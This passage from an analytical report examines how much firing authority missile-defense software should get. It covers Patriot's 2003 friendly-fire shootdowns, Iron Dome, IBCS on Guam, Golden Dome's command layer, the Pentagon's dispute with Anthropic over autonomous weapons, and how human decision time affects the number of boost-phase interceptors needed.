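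The Army also added more oversight to the firing process, put cases like the two shootdowns into its training, and began teaching operators to query the software to check its labels. Hawley thinks accepting that the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But he says training did not get much longer, and the Army still moved people out of console jobs before they became experts. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. He gives no numbers, so it is hard to say how much safer the crews had become.

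The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but this would slow the defense in the combined missile and air attacks that the board expected in future wars. Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, and that operators who supervise too closely can also cause failures. But he thinks the crew must know, from experience with difficult cases, when to trust the software. He warns that when a poorly trained crew operates an automated system, the system is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode.

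### Friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran. All six people aboard ejected and survived. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

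The available reporting points to a fighter rather than the ground battery that phrase suggests. Sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and CENTCOM would not comment during the investigation. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) states without qualification that the Kuwaiti jet was the cause. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, writes that experts who studied images concluded that an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the three F-15Es.

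No inquiry had published a cause by early December 2026. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses but does not explain how the mistake happened. If a pilot did fire the missiles, the incident offers little evidence about automated batteries, though it could still offer a good deal about how forces identify aircraft.

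About 21 hours earlier, defenses in Kuwait had made the opposite mistake, failing to stop an Iranian drone that killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba about 20 minutes after an "all clear". The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report on the Army's review, says that radar never detected the drone. Without a track, neither a faster crew nor an automatic mode could have fired at it.

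### Iron Dome and the choice not to fire

Israel's Iron Dome automates another part of the decision, whether a target is worth an interceptor. Israel has used it since 2011, mostly against short-range rockets, many of which would land in open ground. Its radar tracks each rocket, and software predicts where it will land and checks that point against a map of protected areas. If the rocket would land outside them, the system advises the crew not to intercept it.

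This works because an unguided rocket is predictable once its motor stops. Without air resistance, a rocket fired at the most efficient angle lands at a distance R = v²/g, where v is its speed when the motor stops and g is the acceleration of gravity. A small error in the measured speed shifts the predicted landing point by

error in landing point ≈ 2R × (error in speed / speed)

Ignoring air resistance, a rocket needs a launch speed of about 443 meters per second to travel 20 kilometers, and it flies for about a minute. If the radar misjudges the speed by 2 meters per second, the predicted impact point is off by about 180 meters. Real software also has to account for air resistance and wind, but it can correct the estimate as the rocket flies. Because some error remains, the map needs a safety margin around each town, and a wider margin means firing at more rockets that would have done no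 harm.

Ignoring rockets headed for open ground can save many interceptors. If 60 of 100 rockets are headed there and the crew fires two interceptors at each of the others, it uses 80 interceptors instead of 200. People make the important choice beforehand, when they map the areas to defend. Published accounts differ on whether soldiers must then approve each launch.

Iron Dome has also fired when it should not have. In March 2018 it launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. The Israeli military blamed an oversensitive setting. In 2021 it shot down one of Israel's own drones. Both errors did less harm than those of 2003, largely because no one was in the interceptors' path.

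### What a hypersonic attack asks of the crew

A crew facing a hypersonic missile would like the same advice about what to ignore, but the missile's maneuvers make that advice unreliable. *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat*, a 2025 article in the journal of NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, describes the problem from the console operator's point of view. It was written by Van Wuytswinkel, who served for years with Dutch Patriot units, and Anderson, a US fighter pilot.

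An operator has seconds to decide whether an incoming missile is heading for something on the list of assets to defend, whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional, whether the battery has an interceptor that can stop it, and how many interceptors to fire.

Commanders can settle some of these questions before the attack, such as which assets to defend and what shot doctrine to use. Software can calculate whether an interceptor can reach the missile. Nobody can generally tell from a track what kind of warhead a missile carries, even with more time to think, and the missile's destination stays uncertain until late in its flight. According to the paper, letting a missile pass because it seems to be heading for an undefended area may be an unacceptable gamble if it could be nuclear.

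They conclude that hypersonic weapons compress decision times "beyond human limits", but they recommend keeping a person in charge, with AI combining sensor data, assessing threats, working out the best engagement and presenting clear options. These positions are hard to reconcile, since options are no use to someone who has no time to choose. The recommendation fits the earlier calculations better, because an operator with 104 seconds, or even 42, can choose between prepared options but can't do all of that analysis from scratch.

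They also describe the limits of the interceptors. Ukraine claimed in August 2024 to have stopped 30 of 117 hypersonic missiles, but they caution that the figures leave out how many batteries and interceptors Ukraine had available. They add that the Kinzhal, against which Patriot has done well, is really a ballistic missile with little ability to maneuver. Reported interception rates for the Tsirkon, a true hypersonic cruise missile, are much lower.

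### IBCS and the defense of Guam

A traditional Patriot battery relies on its own radar. The US Army's main solution to this limitation is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), built by Northrop Grumman. IBCS connects radars and launchers of several types to one network, so a crew can see tracks from all the connected radars and launch an interceptor at a target that its own radar has not found. As in the ship example, a radar placed farther forward gives the crew more time to decide.

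A shared picture also lets operators check a suspicious label against another sensor, which the crew that shot down the Tornado could not do. But if the network combines the tracks and attaches a wrong label, every console shows the same error, and operators may take the agreement as confirmation.

The Army is bringing IBCS to Guam, a US island in the western Pacific within range of Chinese missiles. According to Defense News, it is also contributing new radars and the Indirect Fire Protection Capability, a launcher meant mainly to shoot down cruise missiles and drones. The Army expected its part of the defense to be operational in about 2027. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programs, called the 2026 test campaign the "Super Bowl" for Guam. He planned to turn the campaign toward adding AI and autonomy for Golden Dome afterward.

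### Lozano's plan to run batteries with few soldiers

Under the plan Lozano set out in the spring of 2025, the Army would first list what each operator does at every IBCS terminal and launcher. It would then identify the data behind each action, write a "decision rubric" that connects the data to the right decision, and program AI to follow it. At certain trigger points, the software would have to detect that a decision was beyond its authority and pass it to a person.

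Many of these functions don't involve choosing targets. Lozano gives the example of checking that a battery's clock agrees with satellite time, which software can do without changing who has engagement authority. A launcher typically has a crew of two or three soldiers. For Golden Dome, he imagined missiles in containers or in the ground, tested remotely and visited every couple of weeks.

His stated reason was manpower. "There are only so many soldiers within the Army," he said, Defense Daily's *Lozano* reports. He described batteries around Los Angeles, San Francisco and Seattle controlled from a hub at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The remote sites would have to work 99.9 percent of the time, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year, and he acknowledged that the Army does not usually design for that. Because manpower is a concern, part of the pressure to automate would remain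 even if every attack left ample time to decide. Remote control alone would not require giving up human approval, since an officer in Nevada could still approve each launch. But if the Army also wants fewer officers at the hub, each will have more tracks to judge, the same problem that large salvos create.

The hardest part is deciding when the software should refer a decision to a person. Suppose a rule allows automatic fire on ballistic missile tracks only when two radars agree. That rule might not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, because two Patriot batteries reported a missile. A better rule might also require a satellite to have detected a launch, and send the track to a person if none had. Designers would still have to anticipate this kind of error. The Tornado's track met the criteria of the software that mislabeled it, so a trigger based on the software's own uncertainty might never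 have activated.

Lozano said the Army would have to agree on which decisions a person must make, and on outcomes "acceptable to the American public". The stakes are higher near American cities than they were over Iraq because civilian air traffic is denser. US controllers handle about 44,000 flights on an average day, more than the coalition flew in the whole month the Defense Science Board studied. Officers at a remote hub might go years without a real attack, and then receive only the tracks the software could not resolve.

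## How much firing authority would Golden Dome give to machines?

Officials have not said how much firing authority Golden Dome's software will have, and they may not have decided. Gen. Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs the program, wants commanders to be able to choose any level of automation, including none. A former Pentagon official argues that commanders won't have that choice, because nobody could keep up with the attacks the system is meant to stop. The Army's plan for batteries with few soldiers covers only one part of the system.

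### From the executive order to the 2028 target

President Trump began the program, then called the Iron Dome for America, with Executive Order 14186 on January 27, 2025. In the order, he described attack by "ballistic, hypersonic, and cruise missiles, and other advanced aerial attacks" as the most catastrophic threat to the country. The Congressional Research Service notes that he did not name any foreign nation. General Gregory Guillot, who heads US Northern Command, the headquarters that defends North America, told senators about missile threats from China, Russia and North Korea, and about long-range missiles that Iran might develop.

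The order changed the purpose of homeland missile defense. Under the Pentagon's 2019 and 2022 policies, it was meant to stop a few missiles from a state such as North Korea, or an accidental launch, while the threat of nuclear retaliation deterred Russia and China. Trump promised to defend against any foreign aerial attack. Russia or China could launch hundreds of missiles, and most arguments for automating Golden Dome assume an attack of that size.

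The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design. It plans to connect existing defenses, such as the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, Aegis ships, THAAD and Patriot, and to add tracking satellites and space-based interceptors. Slides that Defense One obtained from an August 2025 briefing for contractors also included 11 short-range missile batteries spread across the United States (*New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day*, 2025). The program opened its first operational site, at Fort Story in Virginia, in April 2026.

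Guetlein has divided the work into two stages. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, the first should deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack meant to kill the country's leaders before they can order a response). The second, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons. Defense Daily infers in *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* that the 2028 version could be largely today's ground-based interceptors plus some Patriot and THAAD batteries, with added protection for Washington and for US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces.

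Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. He added $10 billion of that in March 2026 to speed up the space-based parts (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully meets the order. Guetlein says the budget office did not price what he is building. If the 2028 version is as modest as Defense Daily suggests, he may be right about that stage, but the President ordered the larger system.

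Funding is less certain than the schedule implies. Congress gave the program nearly $25 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million in its regular budget and $17.1 billion through a second reconciliation bill, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, 'There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding'* (2026) reports that Guetlein warned in August that if Congress did not find the money, "there is no Golden Dome because there is no funding". In November his deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the office was not concerned about operating under temporary funding because it had already committed all its money to contracts. Those contracts will keep work going for a while but don't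 pay for the next stage.

Senate appropriators have proposed $9.4 billion in regular funding instead of the reconciliation money. Meanwhile, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports that the White House wants Congress to allow $5 billion more for the program under temporary funding. The current temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so a second party-line bill looks unlikely after the new members are seated.

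The largest known awards for new weapons are agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to build prototype space-based interceptors. The companies must pass four tests before the Pentagon decides whether to buy any interceptors: show a design with tested components, build a version that can go into space, prove that it works there, and prove that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. All 12 were moving on from the first test in August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. A separate Missile Defense Agency contract, SHIELD, has a ceiling of $151 billion and lets more than 2,400 companies compete for work, but doesn't guarantee any of them a share.

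### How people command the present system

The existing homeland defense, built around the ground-based interceptors, is small enough for people to run. Software called C2BMC (command and control, battle management and communications) collects tracks from radars and satellites and passes them to the units that need them. In Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Golden Clouds* (2025), the transcript of a US advocacy group's online panel, General Glen VanHerck, a former head of Northern Command, described C2BMC as the command system for these interceptors.

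If North Korea launched five long-range missiles, then at the ten seconds per approval assumed earlier, one officer could approve shots at all five in under a minute. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, describes the present system as someone sitting in a chair in a central control room (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). She thinks that works against one or two missiles, when the defender has about 20 minutes for each. Much of that time probably goes to confirming that the attack is real and reaching the people who can permit a shot.

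Some of the delay comes from disconnected systems and manual coordination rather than from firing authority. VanHerck said that his operations center had 14 separate systems that did not share data. A participant in the August 2025 briefing told Defense One that the services still coordinate a good deal by hand, under extreme time pressure, to point radars and other sensors at new threats. Software that merged the tracks would save time even if a person still approved every shot.

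### The planned command layer

Guetlein calls Golden Dome's command software a "glue layer" that will connect the command systems the services already use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Six companies were working on it in January 2026, and DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the group had grown to nine by August.

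In a speech that month, Guetlein listed what the layer has to do:

1. Combine data from military, commercial, civil and some allied sensors.
2. Work out quickly which objects are threats.
3. Pick the best weapon for each threat.
4. Close the fire-control loop, which means supplying tracks accurate and frequent enough to guide an interceptor to its target.
5. Carry out the engagement.
6. Assess whether it worked.

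These are close to the steps of any missile engagement, but authorization is not listed separately. Guetlein treats it as a setting that commanders choose for the whole process. He also said the program uses AI "primarily" to combine sensor data. Holmes, in Breaking Defense (2026), described a broader role for AI, with a battle management system "powered by AI" that coordinates sensors and interceptors.

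Connecting every system directly to every other takes a lot of links. If n systems each need a link to all the others, the number of links is

n × (n − 1) / 2

so VanHerck's 14 systems would need 91. He proposes a common data layer instead, where each sensor publishes its data and each command post or weapon takes what it needs. The 14 systems would then need only 14 connections, and adding a fifteenth would take one more connection instead of 14. The cost is that a false track in the common layer can reach every console at once, as it could in the Army's IBCS network.

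Step 4 is difficult. The Navy has shown that a sensor in one place can guide an interceptor launched from another, but Golden Dome would have to do this for many missiles at once, with many sensors and many kinds of interceptor. If a radar loses a missile while an interceptor is on its way, another sensor has to take over within seconds, and the software has to verify that both sensors were tracking the same object.

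The program has held two major tests so far. Guetlein said that one in the fall of 2025 hit its target, but gave no details. The other took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that a system there "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" drones and cruise missiles and defeated every threat. Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, described the first large tests more modestly, as ways to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons.

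Hegseth's phrase suggests that no person approved the shots, but "autonomously" could also mean that software did everything up to the shot and an officer made the final decision. Running without human approval is also easier on a missile range, because the testers know what is in the air. The result is encouraging evidence that the links work but weak evidence that the software could avoid firing on an airliner.

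### Proposals for dividing the work

People who work on Golden Dome, or want to, disagree about how much of the firing decision its software should take.

| Speaker | Role | Who would order the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Glen VanHerck | Retired general | A person, on the software's recommendation |
| Dan Wald | Vendor (Booz Allen Hamilton) | Software, with a small crew supervising |
| Michael Guetlein | Official in charge of the program | A person or the software, depending on the setting |
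| Patrick Biltgen | Vendor (Booz Allen Hamilton) | Software, in some scenarios |
| Lisa Porter | Former official | Software, in every large attack |

VanHerck says that software has to rank the threats and recommend engagements because no one could process all the data in real time, but that a person should decide whether to fire.

The closest thing to an official proposal from that period was an item in the August 2025 slides called "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". Officials did not explain what it would mean in practice. The name could describe software that only recommends an interceptor or software that launches one, so the concept can't be placed on the scale.

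Dan Wald, Booz Allen's director of artificial intelligence, said at a conference held alongside the briefing that he wanted to move people from in the loop to on the loop. He also said the software would give "recommendations for intercept", which sounds more like keeping people in the loop. He expected the crew needed for an engagement to fall from about a dozen to "two men in a can". If each approval took ten seconds, twelve operators could approve 120 engagements in 100 seconds, and two could approve 20. A crew of two would have to either approve targets in groups or let the software fire, whatever the system's official mode.

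A year later, in August 2026, Guetlein said the program wants to let the warfighter select how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and that commanders would want more as a fight speeds up. In September he added that in peacetime the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop". Maj. Gen. Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, sounds less willing to wait for human decisions. La Nación's *Estamos actuando con urgencia para forjar un escudo multicapa* reports his view that regional defense must move beyond isolated systems that depend on decisions at human speed, toward an automated network that responds in milliseconds. No one can approve a shot that quickly, so if Piper was including the launch, he was asking for fully automated fire. He may only have meant detecting threats and passing data.

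Patrick Biltgen, Booz Allen's vice president for space AI, called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said some scenarios might require a "full auto mode", according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). Booz Allen is one of the 12 companies with an interceptor agreement, so both he and Wald work for a firm that could profit from more automation.

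Biltgen set the condition that the mode first go through proper verification and validation, which means checking that the software meets its specification and does its job in real use. That is hard to do for rare errors. To show with 95 percent confidence that software mislabels fewer than one flight in N, testers need about 3N flights in a row without an error. At 44,000 US flights a day, testers who only watched real traffic would need about 68 error-free days to show a rate below one in a million. At that rate, software watching all US traffic would still mislabel an airliner about every 23 days. Showing a rate below one in a billion, or about one error in 62 years, would take about 187 error-free years.

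Real batteries would cover only part of the country, and rules about speed and altitude would exclude most airliners, so these figures overstate the danger. Simulation also adds test cases much faster, although it includes only the errors its designers thought of. Testing could probably justify a full auto mode limited to tracks that no aircraft could produce, but justifying one that covers slow, low targets near cities would be much harder.

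### Porter's case for full autonomy

Porter goes further than any current official has in public. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), the transcript of an August 2025 discussion, she says that the timelines rule out having a person in or on the loop, and that only "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control" will work. Michael Griffin, her former superior at the Pentagon, who also worked on the 1980s missile shield, said he agreed.

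She gives three reasons. A large attack would send many missiles against many defenders at once. The attacker would jam communications, so no part of the system could count on reaching the rest. The sensor data would be noisy and would probably include decoys and false signals planted by the enemy. She concludes that there can be no common operating picture, the shared display that lets a commander see the whole battle in real time. Machines would instead exchange data in machine formats that nobody would need to understand.

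The number she offers to show that she isn't exaggerating is weaker evidence than the rest of her argument. She and Griffin calculated that, when one interceptor meets one hypersonic glider, the interceptor gets its last outside update less than about seven seconds before its own seeker has to find the target. But those seconds come after launch. They show that the interceptor has to steer itself at the end, as Patriot's newer interceptors already do. They don't measure how long an officer had to order the launch, which in the earlier glide-phase example was about 17 to 267 seconds, depending on the sensors.

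Her point about communications is much stronger. A battery crew that can't reach headquarters can't ask permission, and one of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 involved a crew whose communications equipment had not arrived. A commander can prepare for this by delegating engagement authority to the battery's officers, which keeps a person in charge of the shot, though one with less information. Delegation doesn't help with a space-based interceptor, which has no crew aboard. If the link to the ground fails, its software either fires by itself or doesn't fire.

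The number of incoming missiles also matters less for some types than for others. Once someone had confirmed an attack, one officer could approve firing on a whole group of long-range warheads in midcourse with little risk to aircraft. Porter's argument applies better to a mixed attack, in which cruise missiles, gliders and drones arrive among ordinary air traffic. The software is also most likely to confuse these targets with something harmless.

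Her case also applies mainly to the 2035 system. She grants that a person can handle a small attack if there are 20 minutes for each missile, and a limited attack by a rogue state is half of what Guetlein plans to deter by 2028.

### The 90-second scenario and the dispute with Anthropic

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made the most direct official case for an autonomous response. He used a missile defense scenario in a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, over whether it could bar the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in December 2025 Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States.

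People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract language allowed missile defense.

Michael confirmed the scenario in a podcast in March 2026. According to WTOP's *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), an Associated Press report, he described having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for this case and for drone swarms. He objected that he could not predict every use for the next 20 years, so he wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, arguing that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. So missile defense was not what finally divided them. Emails that a court released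 in the summer, described in Constantin's *Anthropic* (2026), show the same disagreement over who sets the limits.

The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from defense work. According to news reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the label was unlawful and permanently blocked it.

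The scenario is a weak argument for removing people from the decision. Ninety seconds is close to the 104 seconds in the ship example, which is workable for an officer who already has engagement authority. Michael was right that a human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, but operators already depend on radar and software for this, so his point doesn't settle whether an operator should approve the result.

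He also called an autonomous response low risk "because it's in space". That reasoning applies better to a ballistic missile in midcourse than to a glider, which spends most of its flight inside the atmosphere. Neither side has explained publicly what a language model would do in fire control, where older kinds of software already compute tracks and intercepts.

### Who moves the setting?

Guetlein's selectable setting sounds like a sensible compromise, and Aegis captains already have something like it. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support Golden Dome, accept that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack allows. But they point out that Guetlein has not settled who would control the setting. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system would then carry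 out on its own and which it would refuse, and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers a change in the setting.

Guetlein says "the warfighter" would control the setting for how much firing authority machines have, a term that could mean anyone from a battery crew to a four-star commander. Northern Command is preparing to operate Golden Dome through a task force of about 100 people, Joint Task Force-Gold. US Space Command also has a claim, because much of the tracking and some of the interception would happen in space. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, the heads of both commands are working with Guetlein on the command and control requirements. Riki Ellison, founder of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, expects Northern Command to get the job at first, but he said in 2025 that the commands were still working out who would be responsible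 for the part in space. No public statement identifies the person who would control the setting.

The first-stage mission makes this harder. Permission to fire today's homeland interceptors comes from the President, and a defense against a decapitation strike can't depend on reaching him in time. The authority has to be delegated beforehand. It could go to a commander, a battery crew or software, but the Pentagon has not said which. The program declined to give El Cronista more detail about the mission, citing operational security.

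Guetlein has said only that commanders would want more automation as the fight becomes "exceptionally dynamic". He has not published a threshold for switching to automatic fire, and any threshold has drawbacks. Suppose three officers can approve 30 engagements in a 100-second window, and the system switches to automatic fire at 50 tracks. An attack with 49 missiles would stay below the threshold, and the officers would have no time to approve engagements against 19 of them. Lowering the threshold to 30 closes that gap, but fewer false or harmless tracks are then enough to trigger automatic fire.

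If a person, rather than a preset rule, switches the system to automatic fire, she has to do it before the attack or during the engagement window. Waiting for the first missile uses up time that automatic fire is meant to save. A cautious commander would therefore probably switch to automatic fire early in a crisis and leave it on for days. Most of what the system tracked during that time would be ordinary traffic. If it tracked all US flights and mislabeled one in a million, there would be a nearly even chance of at least one error in a two-week crisis.

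Guetlein has not said whether the setting would apply to everything at once or separately to each region and type of target. This matters because automatic fire against warheads in space is much less risky than automatic fire around Washington, where the first stage may put batteries close to busy airports. A single setting would repeat the nearly all-or-nothing design that Hawley criticized in Patriot.

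If the rule depends on the number of tracks, an attacker could deliberately trigger automatic fire. In the example, thirty cheap drones or thirty false echoes planted in a radar would be enough. The attacker could then try to make the system waste interceptors on decoys or shoot down a civilian aircraft. An attacker who knew the threshold could also stay just under it. Keeping the threshold secret would help only until an attacker learned it, and Guetlein said that hackers began attacking defense companies two days after the Senate confirmed him in July 2025. Joint Task Force-Gold is helping to build the program's cyber defense and plans to have a first stage of protection by the end of 2026, but officials have not explained publicly how the automatic-fire setting would resist deception.

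Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, citing Israel's civil defense as a model. Its radars can trigger a public warning within seconds with no person involved, because the rules already exist and have worked through thousands of real launches. But rules that are good enough for warnings may be nowhere near good enough for interceptors, because an interceptor fired by mistake can kill an aircrew or look like an attack to another country, while a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes.

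They also claim that the government has bought only sensors and weapons so far, not the decision software. This is hard to check, since the nine companies building the command system work largely in secret and may be writing such rules now. Any such rules could also be used outside the homeland. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the same command system may eventually be used by US forces overseas, where the air traffic would be very different and the chain of command would also differ.

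## Why does interception during boost leave least room for a human decision?

The Space Force wants Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors to hit some long-range missiles while their motors are still burning. Today's intercontinental missiles burn for about three to five minutes, and satellites need roughly the first minute to spot the launch and estimate where the missile is heading. That leaves about two to four minutes for both the decision to fire and the interceptor's whole flight. If an officer takes 30 seconds to decide, each interceptor can cover less distance before the motor stops, so the defender needs more interceptors in orbit.

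### Why defenders want to hit a burning missile

Infrared sensors in orbit can detect a rocket's plume, and until the motor stops, the missile is a single large target. Afterward it can release several warheads along with decoys, and in empty space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Williams and Dahlgren (2022) argue that an early hit avoids many of these difficulties because the target hasn't yet deployed its countermeasures or begun to dodge. One hit can also destroy several warheads, as Lockheed Martin, which is competing to build the interceptors, argues in *Extending the Shield Upward*.

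Interceptors based on land, ships or aircraft can rarely reach a missile before its boost ends. Lamb, Grego and colleagues (2025) modeled North Korean launches for the American Physical Society in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*. They noted that interceptors usually have to wait 500 kilometers or more from the point of interception to be safe. Against the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, a 5-kilometer-per-second interceptor could protect Boston only if it was launched from a strip of sea off North Korea's coast, with no time allowed for a decision. Against the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, they found no safe position that would protect Boston.

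Satellites can pass directly over the launch site, which solves the problem of finding safe positions. But because they keep moving and the earth turns beneath them, nearly all of them are over the wrong place at any moment.

### How much of the burn is usable

Solid-fuel motors generally burn faster than liquid-fuel ones. Lamb and colleagues use burn times of 289 seconds for the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and 170 seconds for the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. The second figure is an estimate that comes from a generic solid-fuel missile the American Physical Society modeled in 2003, according to the society's technical supplement (2025).

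Missiles elsewhere have a similar spread of burn times. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a study for a Philadelphia think tank, gives about 245 to 264 seconds for the Russian SS-18 and 186 for the solid-fuel Topol. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a country willing to accept a smaller payload could build a missile that burned for only 100 seconds.

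The defense can't use the beginning of the burn. The physicists assumed in 2003 that clouds would hide a missile until it had climbed to 7 kilometers, which takes a liquid-fuel missile about 45 seconds and a faster solid-fuel one about 30. Sensors then need another 20 seconds to estimate the direction of a liquid-fuel missile and 15 for a solid-fuel one, so the earliest sensible moment to fire is about 65 seconds after a liquid-fuel launch and 45 seconds after a solid-fuel one. Lamb and colleagues kept these numbers in 2025, but that isn't an independent check, because Lamb had co-chaired the 2003 study.

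The last few seconds of boost are also unusable, because stopping the motor a moment early may leave the warhead intact and only make it fall short. Lamb and colleagues calculate that an interceptor has to hit a Hwasong-18 within 165 seconds of launch to protect most of the United States, and within 145 seconds to protect Alaska. They warn that a live warhead could come down in China, Russia, Canada or a different part of the United States. An officer with half a minute to decide would hardly have time to weigh that risk.

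### What a 30-second decision costs

Suppose a solid-fuel missile burns for 170 seconds and the defense has a firm track 60 seconds after launch. That leaves 110 seconds, in which an interceptor flying at 4 kilometers per second covers 440 kilometers. If someone takes 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, the interceptor has 80 seconds and covers 320 kilometers.

The area within reach shrinks with the square of the distance, to 53 percent of what it was. To keep one interceptor within reach of every launch site, the defender then needs nearly twice as many satellites. If t is the time between a firm track and the end of the burn, and d is the time someone takes to decide, the number of satellites grows by a factor of

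(t / (t − d))²

The table applies this to missiles with different burn times, with a firm track at 60 seconds in every case.

| Missile | Burn time | Reach with no decision time | Reach after a 30-second decision | Increase in satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, liquid fuel | 289 s | 916 km | 796 km | 1.3 times |
| Topol, solid fuel | 186 s | 504 km | 384 km | 1.7 times |
| Hwasong-18, solid fuel | 170 s | 440 km | 320 km | 1.9 times |
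| Garwin's fast-burning missile | 100 s | 160 km | 40 km | 16 times |

The calculation assumes that the interceptor reaches full speed instantly, that every shot works, and that an intercept can happen at the very end of the burn. It also ignores the difference in height between satellite and missile. The last row is especially sensitive to the assumptions. With a firm track at 45 seconds instead of 60, the factor would be about five.

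Published estimates show a similar pattern. Lamb and colleagues calculate that a defense against a single Hwasong-15 needs at least 400 interceptors in orbit if it fires almost automatically, and 500 if it allows 30 seconds to decide. Against a single Hwasong-18, the number rises from 1,600 to 3,600, a factor of 2.25 compared with 1.9 in the table. Most of the difference between these factors comes from acceleration. Their interceptor averages 10 g, so it needs about 41 seconds to reach 4 kilometers per second and covers about 80 kilometers less in that time than it would at full speed. Subtracting 80 kilometers from both distances in the example gives 360 and 240 kilometers, and a factor of 2.25. The exact match is a coincidence, since their firing times and deadlines differ slightly from those in the example.

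Using satellites to gain decision time is not new either. *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), the published version of the 2003 study, already tabulated the number of interceptors against decision time.

A human could therefore approve interception during boost, but the defender would need more interceptors in orbit. If an officer with engagement authority were watching the screen and needed only ten seconds, the constellation in the example would have to be 21 percent larger. A one-minute call to the President would make it nearly five times larger. Lamb and colleagues estimate that allowing 30 seconds for a decision against ten Hwasong-15s would require 1,500 extra interceptors, which by their cost figures comes to roughly $30 billion to $50 billion. They think cheaper launches might cut costs by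 a factor of ten or more, but the constellation would still have to grow by the same proportion. Satellites in low orbits also last only about five years, so the defender would have to keep paying to replace the extra interceptors.

The number of missiles is less of a problem for the officer during boost than in a drone raid. If ten missiles rise from one country within a minute, she can approve fire on all of them together, as she could with warheads in midcourse. The greater problem is running out of interceptors. Lamb and colleagues estimate that orbital motion takes about 200 seconds to bring replacements into position, and an attacker can launch all its missiles before then.

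Some planners may already be assuming that no human will decide whether to fire. According to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that stopping ten missiles launched nearly at once would take about 7,800 satellites. Stein and colleagues tried to reproduce the estimate and inferred that it allows about 15 seconds between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. They say this would leave "functionally no decision time" and would require sensors that see through cloud and software that judges the missile's direction almost immediately. The National Academies concluded in 2012 that committing an interceptor before the 45- or 65-second mark was counterproductive. If Stein and colleagues are right about the estimate, one of the main official figures for Golden Dome's cost depends on removing the human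 decision and on much better sensors.

### Midcourse and glide-phase shots from orbit

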